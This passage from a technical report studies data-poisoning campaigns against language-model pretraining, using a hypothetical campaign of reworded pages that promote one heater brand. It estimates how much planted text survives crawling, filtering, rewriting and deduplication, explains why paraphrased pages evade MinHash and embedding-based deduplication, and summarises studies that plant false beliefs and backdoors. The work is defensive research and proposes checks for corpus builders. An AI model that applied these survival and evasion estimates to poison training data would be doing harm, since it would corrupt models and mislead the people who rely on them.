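Lee and colleagues also tried something closer to the heater campaign. They chose 36 recent documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) and had a language model turn each into a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. These explain the same material in different ways, whereas a paraphrase only changes the words. The team kept the total amount of text the same in every condition. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for a model with 7 billion parameters, in the run that most resembled real pretraining:

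| Text added to training | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Copies of the document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The document, paraphrases and new treatments | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New treatments only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Copies and paraphrases did about equally well here, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The gap between them in the last column is about one question out of 322. New treatments did clearly better than either, even though the model in the last row was never trained on the original document. That model did worse only at completing sentences taken almost word for word from the original.

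The advantage of new treatments was small or absent in a 1-billion-parameter model and grew with size up to 32 billion, the largest that Lee and colleagues tested. They point out that the pretraining-like run lasted only 100 steps and began from a late stage of training, so its results may not carry over to a full run.

The heater campaign's parenting blog, buying guide and forum answer are more like these treatments than like paraphrases. Writing varied pages might therefore make the campaign more effective as well as harder to find. If so, defenders couldn't count on a disguised campaign being much bigger than an undisguised one.

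Wide spacing between copies helps the defender. Chang and colleagues argue that if a model meets a fact too rarely, it forgets each encounter before the next, so the encounters never add up. Their experiment spaced the readings about 420 million tokens apart. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 heater pages would be about 40 billion tokens apart on average, nearly a hundred times further. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, a backdoor did build up across gaps of about a billion tokens, but no other text competed with its rare trigger.

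### Planting beliefs with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes plant false beliefs in models, for instance to study whether they can control a model's beliefs. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat an invented claim as fact, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter chatbot and 24 false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

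They also varied how much the documents differed from each other while keeping the number at 40,000. At one extreme, all were paraphrases of a single description. The amount of variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim. But models trained on more varied documents did much better on tests where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

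In another test, the team kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents. For plausible claims, this worked about as well as using 40,000 different documents. For one far-fetched claim, the share of answers agreeing with it fell from 80% to 50% when training used 2,000 documents repeated 20 times each. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were also easier to dislodge by argument. "Brand A heaters are safer" is a plausible claim, so repeated copies would probably work about as well as varied pages when a user simply asks which heater is safer.

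A model can also learn to believe a false fact without reading any document more than once. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents that each model read only once. The beliefs held up better under pushback than those of a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt listed.

The documents in these studies don't have to look authoritative to affect a model. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them, and it made little difference. A defender therefore can't assume that claims on obscure blogs affect a model less than claims that cite experts.

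These results come from fine-tuning a finished chatbot on data in which half the documents push one claim, whereas a campaign would make up only a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. It is also debatable whether the models believe what they say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may be playing a role, or may hold to the claim only in some contexts. But a chatbot that repeats the claim without believing it would do just as much harm to a shopper asking about heaters.

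### What rewording costs a campaign

All the experiments that trained on reworded text found that the copies add up to some extent, but they disagree about how much because they measure different things. A model's recognition of an exact passage falls quickly as the wording changes, while its ability to answer questions about the content stays about the same or improves. Kazdan and colleagues' division of the gradient into surface and semantic parts fits both findings, since rewording would weaken the surface part and leave the semantic part intact.

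The figure of 10,400 short comments for a shift in brand preference would rise to roughly 31,000 to 80,000 reworded comments if a paraphrase were worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy. If rewordings teach a claim as well as copies do, 10,400 would be enough. The lower number seems more likely for a belief, because the 0.13 to 0.34 range comes from a test of exact wording.

Even on the pessimistic figures, rewording helps the attacker, because deduplication reduces 250 exact copies to one. If each paraphrase counts as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, an original and 249 paraphrases would be equivalent to about 33 to 86 exact copies.

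Translation may work less well as a disguise. The gradients of a page and its translation line up in strong models, but a fact learned in one language may still be hard to retrieve in another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that pretraining failed to share invented facts across languages, even though they were spread over 200 to 300 short, varied documents per subject in each language. Heater pages in German might therefore do little to change a chatbot's answers in English.

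None of these studies measured a model's preference between two brands after pretraining on a reworded campaign. A direct test would train the same model on equal amounts of copies, paraphrases and independently written pages, scattered through ordinary web text, and then ask it which heater to buy. It would need several model sizes, because the benefit of varied text grew with model size in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and tests on small models may understate it.

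## Simulations of what survives crawling and filtering

An attacker who wants 250 documents in a corpus has to put more than that on the web, because crawlers miss some text and filters discard most of the rest. The size of this surplus matters to a defender because someone might notice any of the failed attempts. Graf and colleagues estimated the surplus for one route, comments under other people's web pages, in their HalfLife analysis.

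### The inclusion probability of a comment

HalfLife divides the route into three steps and multiplies the chances of getting through each:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

For the first step, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved pages, replaced the existing comments with planted ones and ran Resiliparse on the result. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied the filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%, so:

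P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Most of this loss has little to do with the poison, because the filters judge whole pages and a comment is usually a small part of its page. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, which the team does not regard as significantly different from the 5.5% that passed with planted comments. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on earlier attempts, but survival did not rise significantly.

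The 0.13% is probably too high for a real attacker posting comments. It assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, but only 23% of the 372,883 such pages in a larger count let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%. The team posted comments only on their own test sites to avoid harming real ones, and they acknowledge that hidden bot defences could make the true figure lower. The simulation also assumes that the crawler returns after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it.

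The researchers tested only one open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Survival also depends on how the poisoned text enters a page. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million automated ad slots in the crawled pages, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

### Why deduplication made no difference

Graf and colleagues also tried a deduplication filter that compares whole documents, and it did not reduce survival any further. This is expected when a short comment sits on a different page each time, because such a filter can miss even exact copies of the comment. Suppose two 800-word pages have nothing in common except the same 38-word comment. Each page has 798 three-word sequences, 36 of them from the comment. The pages therefore share 36 of 1,560 distinct sequences, or 2.3%, which is too few for any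 sensible threshold to treat them as near-duplicates.

HalfLife did not simulate the last pass of the *Olmo 3* pipeline, which cuts repeated passages. That pass might catch copied comments if they were long enough, but the Olmo team split the corpus into 56 parts and searched each separately, so 250 copies would average four or five per part. Comments that make the same point in different words would share little text for this pass to match.

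### A bigger footprint on the web

Working backwards from 250 documents in the final corpus gives the size of the campaign at each stage:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Size of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | – | 190,000 |
| Pages with a comment section | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Comments left after text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Pages that pass the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
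| Pages that pass the English filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Pages that pass the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Getting 250 documents into the corpus would therefore take about 190,000 attempted placements. Nearly all would fail because there is nowhere to post, but about 6,300 comments would appear on the web, or 25 for every one that reaches the corpus.

A campaign like this may be easier to detect on the web than in the corpus, mainly because a site's operator can see when a comment arrived and from which network address, information a corpus builder normally doesn't get. One operator would see only one or two of the comments, though, so the pattern would be clearest to a company that screens comments for thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues recommend that sites require accounts, limit the rate of posting and use moderation tools that flag repetitive patterns.

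A corpus builder gains less by searching the raw crawl. Olmo 3's raw pool had about 80 times as many documents as the web part of its final training mix. The comment campaign would be only 25 times larger in the raw pool, so it would make up a smaller fraction of the documents there, despite being a bigger group.

### Planters who own the site

Someone who owns a site can write the whole page instead of looking for an open comment section. The heater campaign's parenting blog and buying guide could be such pages.

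Some site owners already feed bad text to AI crawlers as a protest or a deterrent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of such text. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and 14 from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies fluent text and code containing deliberate errors.

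The team then ran text from Poison Fountain through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The survival rate was 0.1% with DCLM's filters, 13.0% with FineWeb's and 50.8% with C4's. To get 250 such pages through, an owner would need the crawler to store about 250,000, 1,900 or 500 of them, respectively. This wide range is a good reason not to treat HalfLife's 5.5% as typical of other pipelines.

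Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked one prediction against a released corpus. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and the reconstructed pipeline kept 3.0% of archived pages from that source, so about one should have survived. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one. A single page is weak evidence, but it shows that such pages can survive crawling and filtering outside a simulation.

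Sites with a known agenda can contribute far more. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora. A public database lists the outlets, so identifying their articles doesn't require detecting a hidden campaign.

An attacker who owns sites needs fewer placements than one who posts comments, and so leaves less text on the web, but that text is concentrated on particular sites. Blocking three sources would have removed all 564 documents. Spreading the heater pages over 200 purchased domains would avoid that weakness, but it would leave 200 registrations and hosting arrangements for a defender to compare.

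### Expired domains and Wikipedia

Earlier work concentrated on routes where attackers could be nearly sure their data would be included. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two. The first targets image datasets whose publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and choose what later users of the dataset download from it. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

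They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. They found no malicious cases. A corpus builder could run a similar check on text by flagging for review any site that changes its owner and its subject at the same time.

The second route used Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers train on. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. The snapshot would then keep the edit even if an editor soon removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, ignoring blocks and limits on editing. Among the other language editions they studied, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 25%.

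Six of the image datasets now publish a hash of each image, so a downloader can reject any file that differs from the original. This check excludes a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot long enough to apply trusted editors' corrections.

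In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting training data. It warns of both routes, according to *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

These routes are mostly background for a campaign of reworded web pages. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, and Wikipedia's public edit history gives a defender much more information than an ordinary web page does. Hashes can't help with a page that was poisoned from the start.

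### When a model rewrites the training text

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes turning pages into lists of questions and answers, tables, tutorials and mathematical problems, and presents a dataset of 486 billion tokens made with the best recipe. *AFCS* (2026) lists several other such recipes.

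Graf and colleagues tested what this does to poison. They took 257 to 310 documents for each of four attacks, all of which had already passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

| Planted text | What they checked for | Documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
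| A question repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the content that depended on exact characters but kept about two thirds of the content that depended on meaning. This is roughly what a good paraphrase should do, because paraphrasing doesn't require removing a fluent sentence, such as one about heaters.

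Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, used rewriting as a defence. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested it on fine-tuning data with five kinds of backdoor and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the trigger produced the harmful behaviour 74.6% of the time without a defence, 40.2% with rewriting but no trusted examples, and 30.7% with the full method.

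The method also helped against poison with no trigger. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples showed a model complying with harmful requests, undefended models complied with 57% to 76% of such requests in a later test, while defended models complied with 26% to 35%.

In both tests, the poison contained something visibly wrong, either a trigger tied to harmful behaviour or a harmful answer. Halloran and Bhatt did not test plausible false claims or pretraining text. Trusted examples might help a rewriter spot an answer about making weapons, but they would not help it judge which heater is safer.

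Rewriting may multiply a planted claim, although no one has tested this on a campaign. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes rewriting every document in four styles, which turned 10 billion tokens into about 30 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also generates several versions of each page. If a developer made four versions of each of the 250 heater pages and 65.3% of the versions kept the claim, the corpus would contain about 650 rewritten pages making the claim, or about 900 with the originals.

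Honest pages about heaters would also multiply, so the campaign's share of the discussion might hardly change. But the backdoor experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, and Lee and colleagues found that models learn a subject better from new treatments of it than from copies. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on tests of factual knowledge from 51.3% to 54.3%. Such pages could presumably also help a model learn a planted claim. Replacing each page with a single rewritten version would instead remove about a third of the planted claims.

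Either way, it makes sense to look for campaigns before rewriting the pages. Rewriting may remove shared phrases and quirks of style, and it gives all the new pages the style of the rewriting model. The developer would also need to record each new version's source page, so as not to mistake its own rewrites for a campaign.

### Checks that developers could add

Graf and colleagues proposed three checks for corpus builders but did not test how well they work. The first is to drop comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. This is practical because some extraction tools can already leave comments out. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, used that setting. Dropping comments would block most of the route that HalfLife measured, but it would also discard useful discussion and do nothing about pages that an attacker owns.

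The second check uses provenance, or where a text came from. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept comments from anyone. Hu and colleagues go further and suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text in general. Some developers already make similar judgements. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text by topic because of state propaganda. For subjects like heaters, though, much of the honest testimony comes from unknown people on small sites, and a strict rule would remove it along with the campaign's documents.

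The third approach is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added user text as riskier. *RefinedGAW* kept the records needed for this. It reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts, but stored the addresses and dates at which each text had appeared, with links to other versions from the same address.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that, on the wider web, any decision about which domains to trust is ad hoc at best. They raised consensus as a possible alternative, where a developer trusts something only if it appears on many different websites. That would make a single poisoned page useless, but it could help a reworded campaign. The heater claim appears on 200 sites in 250 wordings, so it would pass as consensus unless the developer could show that the sites were not independent.

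## Tests of duplicate-finding algorithms on reworded text

To check whether 200 sites are independent, a developer first has to group their heater pages. Most corpus pipelines already group similar pages to delete duplicates. If the same software also grouped pages that make the same claim in different words, defenders would have much of what they need.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

*Olmo 3* ran exact deduplication, which keeps one document per hash, first within each of its 104 crawls and then across all of them. The first pass removed 24% of the documents and the second removed another 43%. Much of the repetition was therefore between crawls.

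Two pages can also share a long passage while the rest of their text differs. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes how to find such passages with a suffix array:

1. Join all the documents into one very long text.
2. For every position in that text, take the string that runs from there to the end, and sort these strings alphabetically.
3. Compare each string with its neighbour in the sorted list. Strings that begin with the same passage end up next to each other.
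4. Cut any shared beginning that is longer than a set length.

*Olmo 3* set the minimum length of a repeated passage at 500 bytes, or roughly 85 words, and cut 14% of the remaining text. It kept at least one occurrence of each passage, whereas the pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) deletes every occurrence, so it would delete all copies of a paragraph that an attacker pasted into 250 pages. Neither version would remove text from the heater pages, because they have no 85-word passage in common.

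### How MinHash works

The overlapping word sequences that MinHash compares are called shingles. For two documents with shingle sets A and B, the fraction that MinHash estimates is called the Jaccard similarity, s:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two of the heater pages might state their claim like this:

| Page | Sentence | Three-word shingles |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting blog | After our cold winter I can tell other parents that Brand A heaters are safer than Brand B heaters. | 17 |
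| Repair forum | I have repaired both makes for years, and in my experience Brand A is safer than Brand B. | 16 |

The sentences share two shingles, "safer than Brand" and "than Brand B". Together they contain 31 distinct shingles, so s is 2/31, or about 6.5%.

Calculating s for every pair of documents in a corpus would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. Each of the 31 shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number across both documents. The two documents record the same minimum only if they share that shingle, which happens with probability 2/31, or s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minima, and the fraction of positions where two lists agree estimates s.

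The program still has to avoid comparing every list with every other, so it divides each list into bands. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band, and the program can find such pairs by sorting. The 8 numbers in a given band all agree with probability s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 bands is:

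P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At s = 0.8, s⁸ is 0.168. The chance that all 14 bands fail is 0.832¹⁴, or about 0.08, which leaves a 92% chance of a match.

Other teams choose other settings. *Olmo 3* used 26 bands of 11 for its web pages. Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, which describes a corpus of web pages about manufacturing, used 20 bands of 20. The same formula gives these chances of a match:

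| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 20 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.002% |
| 0.2 | 0.004% | 0.00005% | practically zero |

The drop is deliberately steep so that the program doesn't have to check huge numbers of pairs that aren't near-duplicates. The blog and the forum answer have an s of 6.5%, so the first setting has about a 4 in a billion chance of matching them. The 250 heater pages form 31,125 pairs. If every pair were this similar, MinHash would have about a 0.01% chance of matching at least one.

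Shorter shingles would help a little. With one-word shingles, the two sentences share 6 of 28 distinct words, or 21%, but unrelated English pages also share many common words. Longer shingles make the method stricter. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared several deduplication set-ups, all with sequences of 13 tokens. If "much" were added to the sentence about heaters that stay cool to the touch, the new sentence would be 75% similar to the original with three-word shingles, but only 15% similar with 13-word shingles. One extra word matters far less on a full page, but rewording changes nearly every sentence.

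### From pairs to clusters

After finding the matching pairs, the program joins them into clusters. If pages A and B both match page C, all three belong to one cluster, even when A and B share little text. This could help against an attacker who made each page by lightly editing the previous one, because the chain of small edits would connect the first page to the last. It doesn't help with pages written separately.

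Many pipelines then check the matches more carefully. *Olmo 3* calculated exact Jaccard similarities within clusters of fewer than 500 documents and used a stricter MinHash setting for larger ones. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses MinHash as a first filter because it takes little compute, then compares candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. These checks protect legitimate pages from deletion, but they also make reworded pages even less likely to stay in the same cluster.

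Computing requirements are no longer much of an obstacle. In *SEDD*, Son, Kim and Lee (2025) used MinHash to deduplicate 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 older GPUs.

### A test with known duplicates

To measure recall, researchers need documents whose duplicates they already know. Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *LSHBloom*, built such a collection from scientific articles. They made duplicates by extracting an article's text with different tools or by cutting off part of the text. They ran several deduplication methods on sets of 50,000 documents, 10% to 90% of which were duplicates.

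MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates and rarely flagged a document wrongly. One method that matches whole paragraphs found less than 40%. The methods with the highest recall check what share of a document's phrases have occurred anywhere in the text processed so far. In Khan and colleagues' test, these methods raised more false alarms than MinHash, especially when duplicates were rare. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a widely used open corpus, adapted a tool of this type.

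MinHash missed 10% to 30% of the duplicates, even though both versions came from the same article and differed only in extraction errors and missing text. Its recall on independently worded pages must be far lower, and the formula suggests it would be close to zero.

Khan and colleagues also proposed a form of MinHash that replaces the usual index with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether a value has occurred before. On 39 million academic papers, this cut the running time from 37 hours to 3 and the disk space from over 200 gigabytes to 11. A Bloom filter doesn't record which earlier document matched, so a defender would learn that a page had a near-duplicate somewhere in the corpus but would need another search to find it.

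### Semantic deduplication

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead of shingles. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out a procedure that several later pipelines follow:

1. Compute an embedding of each document. For web text, the team ran each document through OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters, and used the model's internal state at the last token.
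2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The team used 11,000 clusters for text.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the document least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

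If the clusters are equal in size, the second step divides the number of comparisons by k. For the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool, 50,000 clusters would reduce 47 billion billion comparisons to about 940 trillion. However, the program never compares documents in different clusters, so it can miss reworded versions of the same document. For example, a heater page written as a parenting story might be grouped with parenting pages, and the buying guide with product reviews.

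*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reduces the risk of missing similar problems in its mathematical collection by searching it in overlapping chunks. Two similar problems on either side of a boundary still appear together in at least one chunk.

Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on C4, a cleaned web corpus. A small model trained on the 80% of the text that SemDeDup kept did about as well as one trained on the 96% that a MinHash-based method kept. They chose each threshold to reach a target corpus size and judged the result by the trained model's performance, so the experiment doesn't show what share of paraphrases SemDeDup finds.

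At strict thresholds, the method mostly deleted documents that shared a template and differed only in a name or place. At looser thresholds, it also deleted advertisements for Nike shoes that had no common template. These advertisements are the study's closest example to the heater campaign, and they suggest that embeddings can group commercial pages with different wording. But the advertisements were all plainly about the same product, which is less true of the campaign's story about a toddler and its answer on a repair forum.

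### Newer versions and their costs

Semantic deduplication can remove a lot of text that MinHash leaves behind. *CuraWeb* used MinHash to reduce 23.3 billion web documents to 8.0 billion, and a semantic stage then removed 19% of those, leaving 6.4 billion. Armingaud and Besançon applied MinHash and SemDeDup to about 21 million pages and kept roughly 4.5 million. Their model had a better average score when trained on the smaller corpus, and training took a third less time.

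NVIDIA's data-processing toolkit, NeMo Curator, includes a version of SemDeDup that needs graphics processors for both the embeddings and the clustering. SemHash, a lighter tool, runs on an ordinary processor. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language-model research, reports that SemHash processed 1.8 million Wikipedia text records in 83 seconds. At that rate, 9.7 billion documents would take about five days, although full web pages are longer than these records and searching slows as a collection grows.

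Storage shouldn't stop a large developer either. *Pythagoras-Prover* uses long embeddings of 3,584 numbers each. At four bytes per number, such embeddings for 9.7 billion documents would take up about 139 terabytes. Khan and colleagues estimate that a conventional MinHash index would need 277 terabytes for only 5 billion documents.

### How often a semantic match is wrong

The *CuraWeb* team had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether pairs of documents with similar embeddings really were duplicates. The middle column of the table gives the share of matches that were wrong:

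| Cosine similarity | Wrong matches when one match is enough | Wrong matches with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

More than a third of the matches were wrong even at a similarity of 0.99 or above. According to *CuraWeb*, specialised technical documents are especially at risk of false matches because they share so much terminology.

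The last column shows the effect of a voting rule. Each match gives a document between 2 and 8 points, depending on the similarity, and the pipeline deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10. Two matches at 0.99 are enough, as are six at 0.91. This rule suits finding campaigns, because a campaign page should have many similar pages, while a page matched by chance may have only one. However, the rule can't separate a campaign from a popular topic, because pages on a popular topic also have many similar pages.

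The semantic stage removed about 1.55 billion documents. If the error rates with voting apply to them, between 340 million and 690 million weren't duplicates. A corpus builder with text to spare may accept that loss. But the list of removed documents is far too long for a defender to use as a list of suspects, and a campaign of 250 pages would account for one entry in 6 million.

A threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another. *CuraWeb* tested four models and rejected one, jina-v3, because more than 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong. It attributed the errors to a "prefix bias", which presumably means that documents with similar openings got high similarity scores even when the rest of their text differed.

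### Searching for paraphrases directly

Some teams have added embeddings to catch rewording. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) first ran MinHash with a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 on factual claims meant for training a claim-checking model. They report that it caught near-duplicates but missed paraphrased pairs. They then removed any claim whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to one they had already kept. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports the same problem with mathematical statements, where exact matching and edit distance missed copies with renamed variables or light rewording. Its team used an embedding similarity threshold of 0.75, chosen by balancing wrongly flagged problems against missed duplicates on a small test set.

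The texts in both collections are short and have one main point each. Web pages are longer and usually make several points, so these thresholds are weak evidence about the heater campaign.

An older test measured recall on paraphrases of longer passages. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed that a chatbot company store everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts against it. With 15 million stored texts, the search recognised 80% to 97% of the paraphrased model texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

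This is good evidence that search can find reworded text when the defender has the original. The heater campaign has no original, only 250 pages that reach the same conclusion in different ways. A 1% error rate would also produce 97 million false alarms across 9.7 billion documents. The method would be more useful later in an investigation, when a defender who already had one suspicious heater page could look up its closest neighbours and read the first few hundred.

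### Same topic, opposite claims

Embeddings tend to capture what a text is about better than which side it takes. SemHash's default embeddings are an extreme case. They come from a method called Model2Vec, which gives each word or part of a word a fixed list of numbers and averages them over the text, so word order has no effect. "Brand A heaters are safer than Brand B heaters" and "Brand B heaters are safer than Brand A heaters" contain the same words, so they get identical embeddings and a cosine similarity of 1.

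Larger embedding models take word order into account and should give these sentences different embeddings. But the sentences share their subject, vocabulary and structure, and differ only in which brand is described as better. The campaign's parenting story and buying guide have little in common except the brand they promote. An honest buying guide that recommends Brand B could therefore be closer in embedding to the campaign's buying guide than the parenting story is.

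Something similar happens with real web pages. *CuraWeb* describes large clusters of pages built from one template, such as tax calculators for different places. In the most repetitive clusters, 99.96% of the documents counted as duplicates. Yet calculators for different places can give different tax rates, and the rate is what their users need.

A cluster about heater safety would probably contain campaign pages, honest praise for Brand A and honest praise for Brand B. Its size would show how much people write about the subject. To check whether the pages favour one brand suspiciously often, a defender would need a further step, such as having a language model record which brand each page favours. A split of 240 pages for Brand A and 10 for Brand B would be worth investigating, though Brand A might simply be better.

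Deduplication could also distort the discussion. If the threshold is loose enough to treat pages from both sides as duplicates, the pipeline keeps only one page from the group, and that page could come from either side.

A defender could easily measure how serious this problem is for a given embedding model. They could take a few thousand product comparisons, swap the brand names in each, and check whether the model rates the swapped version as more similar to the original than a paraphrase is. If it usually does, the model is a poor choice for finding campaigns.

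### Short passages in long pages

An embedding of a whole page mostly reflects whatever fills most of the page. Armingaud and Besançon split documents that were too long for their embedding model into chunks of 512 tokens and averaged the chunks' embeddings. Suppose that two pages on unrelated subjects have ten chunks each, and that one chunk on each page is the same planted text about heaters. Let a be the embedding of every other chunk on the first page, b that of every other chunk on the second, and h that of the planted chunk. If a, b and h all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the pages' embeddings point in the directions 9a + h and 9b + h. Their similarity is then:

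cosine similarity = 1 / (√82 × √82) ≈ 0.01

The score is almost zero even though the planted text is identical on both pages. The planted text would have to fill half of each page to raise the score to 0.5, and three quarters to raise it to 0.9. Embeddings of real texts on unrelated subjects are seldom exactly at right angles, but the surrounding text still dilutes the score in the same way. MinHash has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of identical comments on two 800-word pages.

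The remedy is to give each passage its own embedding, as some systems for tracking news stories do. The web pages in the *Olmo 3* pool contain 8.14 trillion tokens, so splitting them into 512-token chunks would give 16 to 26 billion passages, at most about 2.7 times the number of pages. That seems feasible for a large developer. However, a planted comment of about 50 tokens would make up only a tenth of a chunk, and using 50-token chunks instead would require more than 160 billion embeddings.

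### What developers keep after deduplication

Even if a semantic method grouped all 250 heater pages together, most pipelines would keep one page and discard the group's size, which is the main evidence of a campaign.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one of the most widely used open corpora, which keeps a random page from each MinHash cluster. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled page instead. If someone had added a paragraph about heaters to an old article, the *Olmo 3* pipeline would delete the earlier versions, which a defender needs to compare snapshots.

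Deduplication can also leave multiple copies of a document when it is run separately on parts of a corpus. The *Olmo 3* team divided its documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each one. If an attacker's 250 near-copies were spread evenly over these parts, about 32 would survive, one in each. The FineWeb team tried deduplicating all 96 of its crawls together but got better models by deduplicating each crawl separately. A page that stayed online through twelve crawls could therefore appear in the corpus twelve times.

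Some developers keep duplicate counts, usually to improve quality. *FineWeb2* records the original size of each duplicate cluster and repeats some documents up to ten times in training. To set the number of repeats, the team checked how often its quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size, and gave the most weight to the sizes with the lowest rejection rates. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a European Portuguese corpus, gives documents from larger clusters more weight but caps the weight of very large clusters as likely spam or boilerplate. A moderately large set of near-copies could gain influence under either scheme.

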